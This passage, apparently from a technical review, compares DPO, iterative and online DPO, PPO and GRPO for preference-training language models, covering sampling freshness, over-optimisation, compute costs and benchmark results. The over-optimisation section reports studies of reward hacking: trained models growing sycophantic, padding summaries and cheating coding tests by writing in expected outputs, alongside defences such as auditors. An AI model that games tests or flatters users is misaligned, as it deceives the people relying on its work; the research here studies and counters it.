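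The study also compares how well models classify preference pairs with how well they write responses. The preference model classified pairs more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward did, as in several later experiments. But offline policies that classified the pairs more accurately didn't write noticeably better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, although their implicit rewards classified the original pairs no better than chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that online policies classify poorly because the pairs keep changing during training, so the policy never has time to learn to classify any one set.

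IPO's target policy depends on how the response pairs are sampled. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under certain conditions, sampling more of the better responses makes IPO separate the good responses from each other more sharply. For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −4 and are equally likely under the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, if the data contain the three equally often, IPO's ideal policy gives A about 5 times as often as B. If the data contain 60% A, 35% B and 5% C, as they might after some training, it gives A about 9 times as often as B. The policy becomes less varied even though people's preferences haven't changed. DPO's target wouldn't change this way if Bradley-Terry held and the policy class were expressive enough.

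The two arms in the main comparison may therefore have been converging toward different policies. Comparing them at the same KL divergence reduces this problem, and the replay largely avoids it because both runs used the same pairs.

A more serious limitation is that most of the policies had 770 million parameters, far fewer than current models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 3 and 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled recording came closer to the online result on two of the three datasets they tested. The gap between online training and ordinary offline data narrowed more slowly. For larger models, having the right responses in the data may therefore matter more, and the order of those responses may matter less.

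### How often to refresh the samples

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a larger and more recent model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They varied how often the copy of the model that writes the responses is updated to match the copy being trained. In offline DPO the writing copy is never updated, while in online DPO it is updated after every training step. They also tried updating it every 5, 10 and 100 steps, and compared the results with GRPO.

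A checker marked each maths answer right or wrong, and a public reward model ranked the general chat responses. The table shows accuracy on Math500 (a set of competition problems) and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as scored by two judges.

| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
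| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO in each column. The offline pairs were also the model's own outputs, labelled by the same checker or reward model, so the rest of online DPO's improvement comes from training on fresh outputs rather than from having a reward model. The experiment doesn't show how online training compares with DPO on human-labelled pairs or on responses from other models.

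Occasional updates worked about as well as constant ones. The maths scores with 1, 10 and 100 steps between updates differ by less than two points, with standard errors of more than one point each, so the higher score at 100 steps is probably noise. An interval of 100 steps isn't much shorter than a round of iterative DPO like Dong and colleagues'. On the chat task, however, 100 steps made training too unstable with the settings the researchers used, so they tested 5 and 10 instead.

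In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training on the current model's outputs mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests judged by GPT-4o, GRPO scored 54.3, online DPO 50.4 and offline DPO 38.2. A developer who already samples from the current model may therefore gain little by switching from the DPO loss to reinforcement learning. However, the researchers tested only one starting model, and their reward model favoured long responses, so they adjusted for length when choosing the best version of each policy.

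### When fresh samples make little difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when training on a model's own fresh outputs helps in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They designed tasks that let them control how far the best responses were from the model's usual output. In one task, shorter responses were better, and the best ones were much shorter than those the model usually wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, so the model already wrote good responses often.

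One study trained policies with PPO against a reward model learned from preference pairs. Each update used 64 samples, but the researchers collected between 64 and 256 samples at a time. With 256, the last update in each batch used samples that were three updates old. When short responses were best, fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses. This benefit was larger when the preference data also differed greatly in length from the model's usual output. When average-length responses were best, freshness made no significant difference.

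This agrees with Kim and colleagues' theorem that on-policy training gains little when the starting policy already covers the optimum. In both cases, the gain depends on how often the starting model already writes the kind of response that developers want. For chat models, such responses may often be uncommon, since labellers tend to prefer longer responses than the model usually writes. Tajwar and colleagues did find that fresher samples gave better results when a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on more realistic instructions.

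Two differences may explain why a delay of three updates mattered here but a delay of 100 didn't matter for Lanchantin and colleagues. The PPO experiments mainly compared how fast policies learned, while the Llama experiments compared the best policy from each run. Updates also vary in size, so 100 small ones may change a model less than three large ones.

Samples can be reused for more than one update without harm. When Tajwar and colleagues let PPO take eight updates on each sample instead of one, it did about as well, probably because clipping removes samples that have become too unlikely or too likely. A method that imitates the best of several samples and doesn't use clipping did better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more updates did harm.

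The advantage of online sampling also depends on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for models that predict protein structure, scoring predictions from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the true structure. With 100 labels, there was almost no difference. With 500, online DPO was well ahead, and with 1,000 it averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of labels. The comparison used a single protein, and the result may not carry over to conversations. But it fits the theory, in which both approaches need a first batch of about *C* comparisons before either can learn much.

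For language models, using the model's own responses may matter more than refreshing them. *CroCo* (2026), which uses preference training to improve models across languages, trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on either its own outputs or those of a smaller model, Aya. Training on its own outputs improved on the starting model in 10 of 14 settings. With Aya's outputs, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and some scores fell slightly. *CroCo* argues that the responses' origin matters more than their quality. Aya's responses may have been worse, but Tang and colleagues' experiment supports *CroCo*'s view, since responses from a much better policy didn't help either.

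Sampling once from the starting model may therefore be a reasonable compromise when sampling is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline training of research agents, which may take many steps to search for and read sources before answering. After supervised fine-tuning, the model attempts each task several times, and the two best attempts are paired with the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs for one stage of ordinary DPO. The data are fixed, but they come from the model that DPO then trains, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline arm, where sampling once gave about half the benefit of sampling throughout training.

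## How each method fails when it is pushed too far

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, in both online and offline training. Researchers call it over-optimisation when true quality falls while the training signal keeps improving. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. All three methods train on a substitute for what people want, so each can fail in its own way.

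### A stand-in for true preferences

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would require people to judge many responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this with a design that many later studies copied. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. If the proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

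The design can't detect flaws in the gold model. If the gold model rewards something people would reject on reflection, such as flattery, more of it raises the gold score and looks like an improvement.

### How far RLHF can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues found that one simple curve described the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain from reinforcement learning is roughly

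$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. It is gone by the time *d* is 2.7 times larger, which means a KL divergence 7.4 times that of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed, and small reductions in *b* matter a lot. With *a* at 1, cutting *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

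Two kinds of error contribute to the curve. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, and the other point is error. This noise makes optimization less efficient but can't make quality fall. The second kind, which probably causes the fall, occurs when the reward model scores unfamiliar text. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may give ever higher scores to longer answers, including lengths that no labeller has seen. Gao and colleagues had observed policies writing very long answers where short ones would have been better.

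More comparisons delayed the fall, but earlier work found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain from *M* comparisons grows as √(log *M*). This is because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of 2*M* random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the peak gain by only about 40%. The argument leaves out most of what a reward model can infer about responses outside the data, but the formula fitted well when a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well.

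The rule also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far a policy may drift, should grow with log *M*, so 500 times as much data would justify an increase of only about 6. That number won't carry over to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model without training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selecting the best of several samples.

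### Length, flattery and gamed tests

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured reward exploitation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. After PPO, the model's average summary grew from 142 to 341 tokens. Its rate of sycophancy, defined as abandoning a correct answer when the user objected, rose from 34% to 68%. On coding tasks, the rate at which it cheated the tests rose from 4% to 57%, for example by writing in the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. These habits can also spread to other tasks. In a separate experiment, training a model to exploit a reward model only on coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

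Sycophancy often begins with the labellers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. Each question had 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

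Optimisation can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time, a reward gap of 0.5 under Bradley-Terry, and the reference policy agrees with the user 30% of the time. The optimal policy agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. This happens even though the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences exactly. DPO has the same optimal policy, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent this.

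### DPO: the same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it never searches for responses that a separate reward model overrates. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin between two responses once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

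With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint on drift was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so the damage doesn't require many repetitions of the same examples. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, perhaps because IPO sets a finite target for each pair.

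Gao and colleagues' curve fitted these win rates well, but a plain quadratic in *d* did too, so the fit isn't much evidence of a common cause. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO declines for a different reason, because its loss leaves responses outside the dataset unconstrained. The same gap in coverage let a bad policy match the optimal policy's loss in the earlier example. A dataset of 100,000 pairs imposes at most 100,000 constraints on a policy that spreads its probability over vastly more responses.

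One test of the idea used a small recurrent network trained on a single preference between two sequences. With all three losses, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

This explains how DPO can go wrong, but not why quality rises first. Plausibly, the early updates strengthen features that many good responses share. Later updates mostly widen the margins on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and the data barely constrain where the displaced probability goes. One feature that DPO picks up too readily is length, which accounted for more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. But penalising length didn't prevent the decline, so other features must be involved.

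### How errors build up over rounds

Iterative methods can correct a bad habit in the next round if the labeller recognises it. If the labeller shares the habit, every round adds more pairs that reward it. Hard labels make this worse. When a labeller prefers the flattering answer with 62% probability, a hard label records that answer as the winner every time, and DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model can't counter a unanimous preference.

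Resetting the reference policy after each round removes the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. At β = 1, the optimal rate of agreement would then rise from 30% to 41%, 54% and 66% over three rounds, even if the labels reproduced the 62% preference correctly. With a fixed reference policy, it would stay at 41% after the first round.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and reset the reference policy each time. They used a reward model to label the new responses and flipped some labels at random to imitate noisy data. The table shows win rates against the supervised model.

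| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels the model kept improving, but with 10% or 30% of labels flipped it got worse in the third round. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, so the model barely changed. With 70% flipped, most labels were wrong, and the model got worse every round.

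For the last column, Fu and Xue replaced the latest policy as the reference with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, including the supervised model, which partly restores the anchor. They learned the weights from preference data and discouraged weights that concentrated on a single policy. A plain average also helped, reaching 63.7% with 10% of labels flipped. They didn't test a reference policy fixed at the supervised model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the decline came from the reset.

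The third problem is loss of variety. As a policy concentrates on a few kinds of answer, the labeller has fewer real alternatives to compare and can't choose a better answer that the policy no longer generates.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold model labelled the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model before running PPO again. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised early and never recovered. Its outputs became less varied, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point worked better, but it couldn't correct runs that had badly over-optimised.

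The most reliable recipe restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round and trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Restarting removes the policy's over-optimisation but also its progress, while training on all the labels preserves what the reward model has learned. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained. The experiments used very small models trained with PPO, but iterative DPO may also carry over-optimisation from one round to the next, because it usually continues from the previous policy.

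### Remedies and what each one assumes

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The helpfulness scores come from the sycophancy experiment.

| | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| PPO alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
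| With a reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| With a reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| With an auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Using a stronger KL penalty assumes that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is weakest against habits the reference policy already has. In the flattery example, raising agreement from 30% to 98% takes a KL divergence of only about 1.1.

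*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using an ensemble, a group of reward models whose average or lowest score becomes the reward. The method assumes that the models make different mistakes. If three models score a strange response at 5, 1 and 0, taking the lowest score removes the incentive to produce it. But if all three learned from the same labellers to score flattery highly, the lowest score still rewards flattery. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, they found no clear gain over using only the latest one. With 160 million, taking the average or lowest score performed nearly as well as training one model on all the labels.

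Pessimistic objectives assume that the danger lies in responses the data don't cover. Many reward functions fit a limited dataset about equally well. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) favours those under which even the best policy gains little over a baseline that represents the data. In DPO, this adds a term that raises the probability of responses drawn from the baseline, much like the imitation term in Pang and colleagues' loss. The method also penalises length and allows for a few corrupted labels. But pessimism about unfamiliar responses does not discourage flattery that labellers saw and preferred. When fresh labels are available, Chen and colleagues instead encourage unexplored responses, since new labels can correct a mistake.

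Retraining the reward model on current outputs deals with unfamiliar text more directly. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that splitting the same total drift *d* into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds *b d* log *k* to the gain. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before, as Wolf and colleagues found. Retraining assumes that whoever labels the new outputs can recognise an exploit.

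Beigi and colleagues' own method, the auditor in the last row, is meant to keep up with the policy throughout training. They first train a second policy to find weaknesses in the reward model and a small classifier to detect the resulting exploits from the reward model's hidden states. During RLHF, the classifier then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. The method did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it nearly matched PPO alone. However, all the results in the comparison come from Beigi and colleagues, and the method requires access to the reward model's internals and an extra stage of training.

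New human labels are the only remedy that can reveal a disagreement between the reward model and people, and they help only if people notice the problem. If labellers prefer agreement 62% of the time, more labels from them will only confirm that preference. For this case, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on replies that endorse a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to 30%. They haven't trained a model with this correction. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, considers simple penalties enough for surface-level sycophancy but treats deeper forms as a separate problem.

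### What developers can see during training

Reward is the most visible number in RLHF, but it is one of the least informative. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, and the reward model gave the good responses an average of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. Developers can learn more from KL divergence, response length, disagreement within an ensemble and the samples. A sudden acceleration in the reward is also suspicious, since it occurred when models found ways to cheat the code tests. Sycophancy was harder to detect early because reward and quality rose together for a long time before they diverged.

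Detecting sycophancy requires tests designed for it. A general comparison may even favour the sycophantic model, as when GPT-4o rated a sycophantic PPO model above the supervised one 62% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as the reward score.

Over-optimization is even harder to detect with DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was strongly related to the win rate. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses isn't a reliable warning either, because quality at first improved as that probability fell. Since DPO doesn't generate text during training, developers have to sample from saved copies of the model to see changes in response length or estimate KL divergence. They should save several copies during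 the first pass through the data, because quality may peak that early, and have people or an independent judge compare the copies' responses.

Iterative methods let people inspect each round's samples before the next update and see whether answers are getting longer or nearly identical, or whether more scores are tied. People can't detect a labeller's bias this way, because the labeller approves of the responses that show it. Checking for it requires people to relabel a small sample from each round. Testing on unfamiliar prompts also helps. In the third round of Fu and Xue's experiment with 10% of labels flipped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points on prompts like those used in training and by 6.3 points on prompts from another dataset.

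## Measured results, costs and what developers use

Generating text is the slowest part of preference training. A language model writes a response one token at a time, but it can compute the probability of every token in an existing response in a single pass. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generation took more than 95% of the training time in their PPO runs. DPO on an existing dataset skips this step, which is the main reason it trains faster than PPO.

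### What each method needs

| | Models in memory during training | New responses | Labelling calls | What developers must tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model, reward model, reference policy | Often one per prompt in each pass | One score per response | KL penalty, clipping limit, λ, batch size, learning rates for two networks |
| GRPO | Policy, reward model or checker, usually a reference policy | A group per prompt in each pass | One score per response | KL penalty, clipping limit, group size, learning rate |
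| DPO | Policy and reference policy, or the policy alone | None if the pairs exist | None if the pairs exist | β, learning rate, number of passes |
| Iterative DPO | As for DPO; the reward model can run separately | Several per prompt in each round | One score per response | DPO's settings, number of rounds, samples per prompt, temperature, whether to reset the reference policy |

PPO's value model needs far more memory than its frozen models because developers have to train it. As a rule of thumb, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter with the usual optimiser, and a frozen one needs 2. With 7-billion-parameter models and no memory-saving techniques, PPO would need about 252 gigabytes, GRPO with a reward model 140 and DPO 126, plus working memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that online DPO uses a reward model but no value model, so it would need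 about as much memory as GRPO.

Dropping the value model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains one model to reproduce the reasoning of several models working together, compared PPO with GRPO, which has no value model, using the same frozen reward models. PPO was ahead in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points, and GRPO needed much less computation.

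Tuning effort is harder to measure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls PPO "notoriously unstable", and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows how much the settings can matter. In that paper, Xu, Fu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO cut that to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages in each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%.

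### A case with 50,000 prompts

If a developer has 50,000 prompts and one existing preference pair for each, the number of new responses depends on the settings as much as on the method.

| | Settings | New responses | Responses used in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pass over the existing pairs | 0 | 100,000 |
| PPO | One response per prompt, one pass | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Iterative DPO | Three rounds, eight responses per prompt | 1.2 million | 300,000 |
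| GRPO | Eight responses per prompt, three passes | 1.2 million | Up to 1.2 million |

The PPO row follows Ivison and colleagues' settings. Xu and colleagues made 16 passes over their programming problems, and the same number of passes here would produce 800,000 responses. The GRPO group size comes from *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). A single GRPO pass would need only 400,000 responses. Iterative DPO and GRPO generate the same number of responses in this example, but iterative DPO keeps only the best and worst of every eight, so it runs the compute-intensive training step on a quarter as many.

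A reward model would have to score all 1.2 million responses, which takes much less compute than generating them. Having people judge them all would be prohibitively expensive. Comparing one pair per prompt in each round would take 150,000 human judgements. Finding the best and worst of eight responses by comparing them in pairs can take ten judgements for each set, or 1.5 million in all.

The zero for DPO is also a little misleading, because somebody wrote the original 100,000 responses and labelled the 50,000 pairs. RLHF needs such data too, to fit its reward model, unless the developer uses a public reward model or a checker.

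### Measured training times

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, timed several methods in one codebase. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, reported their training time alongside that of two reinforcement learning projects, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, which used the same starting model and the same 8,000 maths problems.

| Model size | Method | Processors and time | Processor-hours |
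|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 1 H100, 20 minutes | 0.33 |
| 1.5 billion | A GRPO variant | 2 H100s, about 84 minutes | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | Iterative DPO, six rounds | 4 A800s, under 1 day | Under 96 |
| 7 billion | Reinforcement learning (PURE-VR) | 8 A100s, 1 day | 192 |
| 7 billion | Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero) | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 1,152 |

In Li's test, reinforcement learning took about eight times as much processor time as DPO. The DPO figure covers training but apparently not generating the preference pairs. Oddly, the GRPO variant took more than twice as long on a model a third of the size, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

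Iterative DPO used less than half the GPU time of PURE-VR and less than a tenth of SimpleRL-Zero's. SimpleRL-Zero used six times as much GPU time as PURE-VR, and the difference in computation is larger still because it ran on H100s, which are faster than PURE-VR's A100s. How a team implements and runs reinforcement learning can therefore affect compute use more than the choice between reinforcement learning and iterative DPO. In Tu and colleagues' runs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and 1 hour of training.

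Developers can also trade quality for speed within one method. When Ivison and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, a PPO run took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. They updated the policy eight times between sampling steps, so later updates used responses from a slightly older version of the policy. At first this badly destabilised training, because the value model's predictions were also out of date. Recomputing those predictions before every update fixed the problem.

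### Early contests between PPO and DPO

A fair comparison has to match more than the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DDO-RM, argue that a method using a reward model should be compared with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. None of the following comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning fully meets that standard, so it matters which method each mismatch favours.

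By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while developers had built the best-known chatbots with PPO. Xu and colleagues tried to explain this difference. As part of their explanation, they proved that DPO allows every solution PPO can reach, plus some that PPO excludes.

The first half follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If a reward function fits the pairs as well as possible, its optimal policy has an equally low DPO loss, so DPO could also have found that policy.

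For the second half, they use a more extreme version of the earlier example in which a bad policy matched the optimal policy's DPO loss. The reference policy gives A and B 50% of the time each and never gives C, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% has a DPO loss of zero, because it never gives B. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty for giving C at all is infinite.

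That second half depends on C's reference probability being exactly zero, but a language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. Once C's probability is above zero, the bad policy's own implicit reward fits the comparison just as well and makes that policy optimal. The two methods then have the same set of solutions, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. It is less clear whether a reward model would ever learn such an extreme score for C in practice. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 11% to 23%, while the KL penalty kept PPO from making the same mistake.

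Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on dialogue and safety with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and on programming with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

| | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, scored by a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
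| Introductory programming problems (APPS) | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming (CodeContests) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, PPO had a small lead over iterative DPO. People preferred PPO's response 38% of the time and iterative DPO's 33%, and the rest were ties. PPO led ordinary DPO by 45% to 29%. In the safety test, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was less helpful than the model it started from.

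The training behind the apparently decisive programming results favoured PPO. On APPS, PPO and iterative DPO used the same test cases to label outputs, so neither had better feedback. But the researchers trained PPO for 16 passes over the problems and kept its best checkpoint, while they trained DPO for one pass because its performance was already getting worse. They had also found three improvements to PPO, whereas for DPO they searched over batch sizes and β but kept the learning rate fixed. Ivison and colleagues, who searched more widely, settled on half that learning rate and a tenth of the default β.

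The DPO model's score of zero on CodeContests probably reflects a broken run, because the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The training pairs came from the dataset rather than from the model, and the loss lacked the imitation term that greatly raised accuracy in Pang and colleagues' maths experiments.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO was much more sensitive than PPO to the choice of reference model. When they replaced a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter reference model with the original pretrained one, which was less like the preference data, DPO's average score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%. Unequal training can't easily explain so large a difference. A developer who plans to use DPO on someone else's preference pairs should therefore fine-tune the model on similar responses first.

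### When both sides are well tuned

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more fairly by training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same labelled pairs from five preference datasets. They tuned both methods in pilot runs. PPO scored higher overall on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points.

PPO's lead over DPO was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, while DPO was 2.5 points ahead on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers apparently liked some toxic answers. Models trained on it scored 79.4 on safety with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

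The comparison favours PPO because compute wasn't matched and PPO also learned from tens of thousands of extra responses. But the labelled data was the same, so the experiment is still good evidence that PPO gives a slightly better model when trained with these pairs and a large enough compute budget.

Changing the data had a much larger effect. With DPO alone, 14 datasets gave overall scores from 51.5 to 61.0, and several left the model below its starting score of 56.8. The best was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each response on several qualities. Pairs written by strong, middling and weak models gave similar scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the researchers credit the preference judgements more than the quality of the responses.

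Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the gain from picking the best of 16 samples, from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the overall score after PPO training only from 62.2 to 62.8. The only large improvement was in school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training with the larger reward model on prompts from that test's training set raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% before preference training. Iterative DPO can also use such unlabelled prompts, but ordinary DPO can't.

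### Iterative DPO against reinforcement learning on maths

When an automatic checker can label the answers, neither method needs a learned reward model, which simplifies the comparison. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of iterative DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths. Each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution generated by the model. To keep the samples varied, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 after three rounds and to 1.2 for the last round.

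| | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero) | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PURE-VR) | 47.7% |

These scores are effectively tied. One of the five tests, from the AIME competition, has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there would have put iterative DPO first.

The methods shared the same starting model, problems and kind of labeller. They differed in compute, which favours reinforcement learning and makes the tie more impressive for DPO. Two other differences may favour DPO. The researchers tuned their own method but used the rival methods as published, and they took SimpleRL-Zero's scores from its own report instead of testing it. Their finding still agrees with a more tightly controlled experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which online DPO and GRPO also tied on maths.

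The result may not hold for other starting models. In a separate test, a single round of DPO on the model's own solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4% to 26.5% at best. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to re-check its work before DPO, and they think training strengthened this habit instead of creating it. They also warn that DPO explores too little to keep improving over long training runs. Their experiment ended after six rounds, so it can't settle the most important open question in the comparison, which is whether reinforcement learning would still be improving long after iterative DPO had run out of useful pairs.

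### A controlled comparison from 2026

Li tried to remove differences between codebases by running eight methods in one framework, on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The results on two tests at 1.5 billion parameters were as follows.

| | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% |
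| SGRPO, a GRPO variant | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
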